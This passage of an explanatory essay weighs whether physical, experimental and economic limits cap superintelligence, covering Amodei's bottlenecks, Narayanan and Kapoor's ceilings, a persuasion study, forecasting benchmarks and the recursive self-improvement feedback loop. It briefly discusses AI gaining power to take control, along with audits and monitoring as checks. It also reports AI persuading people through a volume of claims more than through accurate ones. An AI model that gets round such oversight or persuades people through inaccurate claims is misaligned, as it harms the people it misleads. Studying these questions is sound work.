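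The device has to keep working, however, because a chaotic system stops doing what its controller wants once the controller loses contact with it, as one reader pointed out in the comments on *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*. Chaos therefore rules out plans that depend on one small action setting off a long, precise chain of events, but not plans that someone can correct along the way. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence*, another reply to AI Impacts, adds that a machine could face these limits and still outsmart people. Predicting slightly further ahead than a rival is an advantage even if nobody can predict very far.

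### Experiments, trials and construction

Even a system that understood biology perfectly would have to wait for cells to grow. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, borrows an idea from economics to argue that once intelligence is plentiful, something else will limit progress, just as an air force with too few planes gains little from hiring more pilots. He lists five possible limits: the speed of the outside world, the need for data, intrinsic complexity such as chaos, constraints from humans, and physical laws. He expects intelligent systems to find ways around many of these over time, but not around physical laws.

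The **speed of the outside world** matters most when each experiment depends on the one before. If developing a treatment takes 24 experiments in sequence and each lasts a month, the work takes two years even if the thinking is instantaneous. Amodei guesses that AI could produce 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years, but he is very sceptical of 100 years of progress in one year, because too many experiments would have to succeed the first time.

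Running experiments in parallel can shorten a sequence, but it takes more experiments. Suppose each experiment has two possible results. A laboratory could start the first experiment and both possible follow-ups at the same time, then ignore the follow-up it turned out not to need. Running eight rounds at once takes 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 128 = 255 experiments. Three such blocks, run one after another, would finish the 24 rounds in three months instead of two years, with 765 experiments instead of 24. This works only if researchers can list the possible results in advance and no experiment needs material that an earlier one produces. After a surprising result, which is often the most valuable kind, they would have to plan a new follow-up and wait for its result.

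Simulation would remove the wait for experiments where it is accurate enough. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program, predicts protein shapes that researchers once had to determine in the laboratory. Nobody can yet simulate a whole patient well enough to replace a drug trial, and checking such a simulation would require real trials.

Clinical trials are slow partly because most new drugs help only a little. By a standard formula, a trial needs about 1,560 patients per group to detect an increase in the recovery rate from 50 to 55 percent. If 90 percent recover with the new drug, about 17 per group are enough, although regulators would want more to check for side effects. A more intelligent drug designer could therefore shorten trials by producing drugs with larger effects. Amodei points out that regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months and argues that two months would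 have been possible.

Larger trials can't replace time when an effect is slow. Researchers who follow 10,000 people for one year will see about as many heart attacks as if they had followed 1,000 people for ten years, but they will miss any harm that takes ten years to appear. Ageing is the extreme case. Amodei thinks AI-driven medicine might double the human lifespan to about 150 years, but concedes that researchers might not know for some time that they had succeeded. A 60-year-old who took a life-extending drug today would not reach 150 for another 90 years. Researchers could get faster answers from a chemical marker of ageing in the blood, once they had shown that the marker predicts how long people live.

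The need for data is hardest to avoid when nobody has made the relevant observation. Particle physicists have many theories and too few measurements to choose between them. Simulation doesn't help, because simulated particles follow whatever theory the programmer used. Collecting more data requires a bigger accelerator, and CERN, the European physics laboratory, took about ten years to build its current one. A superintelligent system could improve the design and run many parts of the construction in parallel, but concrete would still take time to set, and factories can make only a limited number of magnets a year.

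In other cases the data already exist but nobody has seen their significance. Biologists have known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but they took another 25 years to realize that it could edit genes. Amodei takes such delays as evidence that more intelligence would greatly speed up biology. They are good evidence that some discoveries were delayed by the lack of an idea, but such examples leave out the ideas that experiments quickly showed to be wrong.

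For **intrinsic complexity**, parallel simulations can show how likely each outcome is, as weather services do by running many forecasts from slightly different starting points, but they do little to extend how far ahead any one forecast can reach. **Constraints from humans** include trial regulations, people's habits and the behaviour of governments. Different countries could test different rules at the same time, but simulation can't replace a patient's consent. Unlike the others, this constraint applies only to a system that respects it, and Amodei explicitly assumes one that does.

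Some readers think Amodei underestimates what a much more capable system could do. In the online discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, one critic doubts that anyone can be confident that most of these bottlenecks are unavoidable. The speculative experiments above partly support the critic, since they cut the waiting time by seven-eighths without any advance in biology. Amodei is also open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, far above his main estimate. The disagreement depends largely on how many rounds of experiment a typical discovery needs and how many of them researchers could plan in advance. Neither Amodei nor his critic estimates these numbers.

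## Evidence on whether ability levels off near the human level

The laws of physics allow computers far more powerful than a brain, but extra power helps little on a task that people already do almost perfectly. The *ceiling* of a task is the best performance any system could reach on it. If people are close to the ceiling on most tasks that matter, a superintelligent system would have little advantage over them.

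Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, make the best-known case for ceilings of this kind in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

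### Intelligence, power and speed

Narayanan and Kapoor think intelligence is too poorly defined to compare across species, so they reject the idea of a single scale from mice through people to superintelligence. They think the effects of AI depend on power, by which they mean the ability to modify one's environment. Modern people have nearly the same bodies and brains as their distant ancestors, but better knowledge and tools let them change the planet's climate. In that sense, Narayanan and Kapoor consider modern people already "superintelligent" compared with people who lived before technology, and they see AI as another tool that adds to human power.

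They accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. But a capable system can't take control unless it also gains power, and they think people can prevent that with measures such as audits, monitoring and restricted access.

Their argument for ceilings starts with the limits of human ability, the most important of which is speed. Machines dominate chess because it rewards fast calculation, but most work does not. Where speed is essential, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build narrow automatic tools and people keep control of the overall system. In many other tasks, they argue, most of the remaining error is "irreducible" because the events themselves involve chance, and people are already close to the lowest error possible.

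Narayanan and Kapoor say there is no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people who are using AI. They also concede that a chess player with an engine can hardly do better than defer to it. Their claim is too easy to defend, because someone who copies every move from an engine plays exactly as well as the engine, and the comparison could never show a machine ahead. Genewein and colleagues avoided this problem by giving their imaginary experts only the technology of 2010. Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions about forecasting and persuasion are more informative, because they allow people only simple tools and could turn out to be wrong.

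### Ceilings in games

Ability at noughts and crosses has a low ceiling. A careful child can learn never to lose, and after that even a superintelligent opponent can only draw. The ceiling is much higher in draughts, but the American champion Marion Tinsley came close to it, losing fewer than ten games in four decades. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues proved that perfect play by both sides ends in a draw, so a perfect machine would have gained little against Tinsley.

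The upper limit of chess ability is far above the best human players. In 2007 the engine Rybka started every game of a match against the grandmaster Jaan Ehlvest a pawn down and still won 5.5 to 2.5. More recently, versions of the engine Leela have beaten grandmasters in fast online games after starting without a knight. These versions learn to set problems for human opponents, and fast games favour machines, so Leela might not overcome the same handicap in a slow game.

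Handicap games in chess measure how far people are from perfect play. As far as anyone can tell, the side that starts without a knight loses if its opponent plays perfectly. The engine gives up a knight and still wins because its human opponents make mistakes worth more than the knight.

Speed explains only part of chess engines' advantage over people. In 2024 Anian Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a network to choose moves by evaluating the current position without searching ahead, and it reached a grandmaster-level rating in fast games against people. Fast calculation still contributed to its training, because an ordinary engine had scored the training positions by searching.

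### Persuasion against champions and professionals

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on persuasion, with almost 19,000 typed conversations. In the first three, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it for about 14 minutes with a person or an AI model, and rated it again. They did not know which kind of partner they had. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something non-political, and the researchers measured persuasion as the shift in participants' ratings beyond the shift in that group's.

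The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, four of them world champions. They chose the topics, were paid for about eight hours of research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
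| Best performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Before the last of these comparisons, 43 debaters spent two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. They could practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The researchers estimated that this made them only one point more persuasive, which could be due to chance.

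The AI models averaged about 13 points, while the highest estimate for any individual human persuader was 9.9. From the human results alone, one might have concluded that the ceiling was about ten points. People may stop improving because of human limits, even when the task allows better performance.

The limit here was apparently how fast people can write. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word message, whereas the AI produced 294 words almost at once. When the researchers held the AI to messages of human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of −1.7 to 1.6. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, compared with 12 for the restricted version. Across all the groups, the number of claims strongly predicted persuasiveness, and was a better predictor than the number of accurate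 claims.

The conditions may have exaggerated the AI's advantage. To keep AI-written text out of the human messages, the researchers disabled copying and pasting, and people could not type while they waited for a reply. A campaign worker with a file of prepared answers might do better. The experiments also provide little evidence about conversations in person or between friends.

People give up nothing by changing their opinion about a policy, so these three experiments don't test the prediction about self-interest. In the fourth, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI model or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with a non-political chat, the AI increased the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers increased it by 7 pence. Narayanan and Kapoor had dismissed an earlier test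 in which people gave up a £20 bonus to charity, because people often donate willingly. That objection is reasonable and leaves their prediction untested. But their broader claim that speed is irrelevant in most areas looks weaker, since speed seems to explain most of the AI's advantage in a task closely related to one of their examples.

The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect from 7.3 to 0.4. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation. One conversation may well have only a short-lived influence on a stranger, even if a machine can have a larger effect on the day. Nobody has yet tested whether repeated conversations would have a lasting effect.

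A critic on LessWrong argues in *AI is not normal technology* that the predictions about persuasion and forecasting are failing or soon will. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor say that the core of their thesis is its account of how AI affects society, not any specific impact. One wrong prediction would not refute that account, but a wrong prediction about persuasion would still matter, because their essay says that AI is much easier to control if superhuman persuasion turns out to be an unfounded concern.

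### Forecasting and the size of the remaining error

The usual measure of a forecast is the *Brier score*. It is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where 1 means that the event happened and 0 means that it did not. Lower is better. If an event has a true probability p and a forecaster says q, the expected score is

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

Even a perfect forecaster can't avoid the irreducible error, p(1 − p), where p is the true probability. If p is 90 percent, someone who says 90 percent can expect a score of 0.09, and someone who says 80 percent can expect 0.10.

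ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, asks people and models about events that have not happened yet, so nobody can have memorized the answers. In October 2025 the institute reported a score of 0.081 for superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, and 0.101 for GPT-4.5, the best model at the time (lower is better). Extending the trend, the institute expected models to match superforecasters around November 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028.

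The Metaculus Cup is a public contest in which people and programs forecast the same events. In summer 2025 a system from the British start-up Mantic came eighth among more than 500 entrants. Entrants gain by updating their forecasts often and covering many questions, so the ranking measures diligence as well as judgement, which gives tireless programs an advantage. In a separate comparison that spring, a team of professional forecasters clearly beat the best team of bots.

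These results fit Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, but they come from 2025, and much stronger models have appeared since. The results would also have looked like this if models were on their way to surpassing people.

A narrow win by a machine would not show whether a ceiling was close. Suppose a new model scored 0.078 against the superforecasters' 0.081, where lower is better. If the lowest possible score were 0.075, people would be within 0.006 of it and the model would have little left to gain. If it were 0.03, both could still improve a lot. We can't tell which is true from the scores alone, because nobody knows the true probability of a one-off event.

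The lowest possible score also depends on what the forecaster knows. An election that looks like a coin toss to newspaper readers may look nearly decided to someone with excellent private polls. A machine that read every local newspaper in a country might reduce error that had seemed irreducible, but it couldn't remove the kind of uncertainty that limits weather forecasts.

Disagreement between forecasters gives some evidence about how much they could still improve. If one forecaster says 60 percent and another says 80 percent for the same event, they can't both be right, and their expected scores must average at least 0.01 above the irreducible error. Frequent disagreement among the best forecasters would therefore show that some of them could improve. Agreement would be weaker evidence of a ceiling, since they might all share the same mistake.

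A small advantage can also be worth a lot when used often. A trader who has a 53 percent chance of winning each of 1,000 independent even-money bets will finish ahead about 97 percent of the time. People could therefore be close to the best possible accuracy on a single forecast and still lose badly to a machine over a year.

### Novices in the laboratory

Much of science, unlike forecasting and persuasion, also requires manual skill. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models help beginners with laboratory work. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models from mid-2025. Over eight weeks, the participants attempted, without human guidance, five tasks that together model the production of a virus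 from its known genetic sequence.

Only four of the 77 people in the AI group (5.2 percent) and five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6 percent) completed the three core tasks. More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8 percent versus 55.3 percent), but the difference could have been due to chance. In a later analysis that pooled all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI users also got further on average, with a higher share of them reaching 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.

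The trial had only nine successes in total, too few to rule out a useful effect on the main outcome. By the standard formula, researchers would need about 320 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate from 6.6 percent. The result is evidence against a very large benefit, but not evidence that AI gave no help.

Records of what participants did suggest that part of the difficulty was bad advice from the AI models, which often recommended incorrect DNA sequences and materials. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the weeks, participants with AI became less convinced that it helped, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

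The trial provides little evidence about whether AI ability has a ceiling, because it measured what beginners could do with advice from models that are now out of date. It does show that high scores on biology tests don't automatically lead to results in the laboratory. This supports the distinction between intelligence and power, at least while a machine has to rely on inexperienced people to do the laboratory work.

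### Mathematics without a laboratory

Mathematical research can be done without a laboratory, and chance doesn't affect whether a proof is correct. Genewein and colleagues list several recent mathematical results that AI systems produced. They did not check these results, and the evidence for them varies widely.

| Result | What supports it so far |
|---|---|
| A method for multiplying two 4-by-4 grids of complex numbers with 48 multiplications instead of 49 | Anyone can check the formula by working through it |
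| The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, about the limits of quantum computers | A proposed proof written in Lean, whose formal statement people still need to compare with the conjecture |
| Disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis | Two candidate proofs, which specialists are reviewing |
| A case in which the Navier–Stokes equations for fluids break down when an outside force acts on the fluid | OpenAI's claim, which this evidence does not independently confirm |

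OpenAI's hundreds of other manuscripts need the same care, especially those without a Lean proof. If even a few of the major results are correct, mathematicians were well below the ceiling at proving theorems, because people had tried these problems and failed. Some lesser problems may have stayed open only because few specialists worked on them. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept this, since they expect ceilings mainly where chance limits performance, but mathematics is a large exception to their expectation that machines will far surpass people on relatively few real-world tasks.

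The saving of one multiplication out of 49 is harder to interpret. The previous method dated from 1969, so either people had already come very close to the limit, or both they and the machine missed a much better method. Determining which is true would require a proof of the smallest possible number of multiplications.

### Arguments that self-improvement must slow down

AI systems might surpass people at many tasks and then level off because better systems become too hard to build. The mathematician I. J. Good argued the opposite in 1965. He wrote that a machine better than people at designing machines would unquestionably set off an "intelligence explosion".

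Yampolskiy's *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI* (2015) collects reasons to doubt that an AI could keep improving itself without limit. One is that some algorithms are already close to the best possible. For example, any program that sorts a million names by comparing pairs needs at least 18.5 million comparisons in the worst case, and standard methods need only slightly more. A self-improving system could therefore gain almost nothing by rewriting its sorting code.

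The computer scientist Matt Mahoney makes another argument, using Kolmogorov complexity. Suppose a program repeatedly rewrites itself without receiving any new data. Anyone could reproduce its latest version from the original program and the number of rewrites. A trillion is a 40-bit number, so a trillion rewrites can add only about 40 bits of complexity, plus a small constant.

The calculation is correct, but complexity is a poor measure of ability. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero started with little more than the rules of chess and taught itself to play far better than any person, using only a short learning program and a great deal of computing. Mahoney's argument does show that a system can't learn facts about the outside world without observing it.

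Gödel's second theorem is a further obstacle. Suppose a system will replace itself only after proving that its successor's reasoning is sound. If the successor uses the same axioms, the system can't complete that proof unless its own axioms are inconsistent. It would have to give each successor weaker axioms or accept some risk. Human engineers accept such risks all the time when they approve software based on tests instead of proofs. The theorem therefore limits guaranteed self-improvement much more than self-improvement in general.

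The philosopher David Thorstad relies more on history in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He argues that growth tends to slow because good ideas become harder to find. Keeping up the pace of progress in computer chips, for example, came to require about 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. He adds that bottlenecks and limited resources slow growth further, and that exponential increases in computing have often brought only steady gains in performance, including in chess.

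Explosive growth requires each round of improvement to arrive faster than the last. If the first doubling of ability took a year, the second six months, the third three months and so on, ability would become infinite after two years, which is physically impossible. Genewein and colleagues call sustained growth of this kind a strong assumption and note that growth in finite systems usually flattens into an S-shaped curve. They add that nobody knows where the curve would flatten for AI research. Thorstad's argument gives good reason to doubt an endless explosion, but ability could still end up far above the human level before growth stops.

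### Measuring the feedback loop

AI already contributes to AI research, so economists can try to measure whether this effect is strong enough to sustain itself. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines *self-sustaining acceleration* as progress that keeps speeding up even if companies add no more researchers or computing. It concludes that automating all research wouldn't guarantee such acceleration, because each discovery might make the next one harder.

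They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one number. For scale, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Claude Opus 4.7. The calculation follows a gain around the loop.

1. Make training 1 percent more efficient. This raises the index by about 0.065 points.
2. Multiply that by the increase in research productivity per point. At 15 percent per point, productivity rises by about 1 percent.
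3. Assume that 1 percent more research effort eventually makes training another 1 percent more efficient. The loop has then reproduced the original gain.

Progress would accelerate by itself if each index point raised productivity by more than about 15 percent. To estimate the current figure, Cunningham and colleagues use a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. They compare this with roughly no benefit when Claude 3.7 Sonnet appeared in February 2025. Opus 4.8 is 16 index points above that model, so a fourfold gain works out at about 9 percent per point. They think the engineers probably overestimated the gain, and a twofold gain would give about 4 percent.

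Even with feedback at 9 percent per point, an initial gain of 1 percent would lead to another 0.6 percent, then about 0.3 percent and so on, for a total of roughly 2.4 percent. The loop would therefore more than double the effect of outside effort, but progress would slow if that effort stopped growing.

The conclusion that the loop is too weak depends on uncertain numbers. The 15 percent threshold applies if training becomes three times as efficient each year while research effort also triples. The paper also cites an estimate of tenfold efficiency gains. With that figure and the same growth in effort, the threshold would fall to about 7 percent, below the 9 percent estimate. Cunningham and colleagues admit that they have almost no direct evidence for the most important quantity, the effect of better AI on total research effort.

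They do think the feedback is strengthening. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. This shows how heavily its researchers use AI, but a company's use of a tool can grow much faster than the benefits.

Even a self-sustaining acceleration could be temporary. Suppose training has two necessary steps that each take half the computing, and AI can improve only one. Cutting that step's computing to zero would double overall efficiency, but AI could then improve it no further. Some components also have little room for improvement. Code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

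Computing power could be another bottleneck, because some better algorithms help only in very large training runs. They would bring little benefit if companies ran out of money or electricity for larger runs. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects.

An acceleration could also be confined to tasks that a computer can check quickly, such as programming and mathematics. Models might then get much better at improving their own training code without getting much better at forecasting elections, where a forecaster has to wait for the result. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one, but they note it could spread. A system that was good only at improving algorithms might discover how to learn from far fewer examples, which would help in fields where data are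 scarce.
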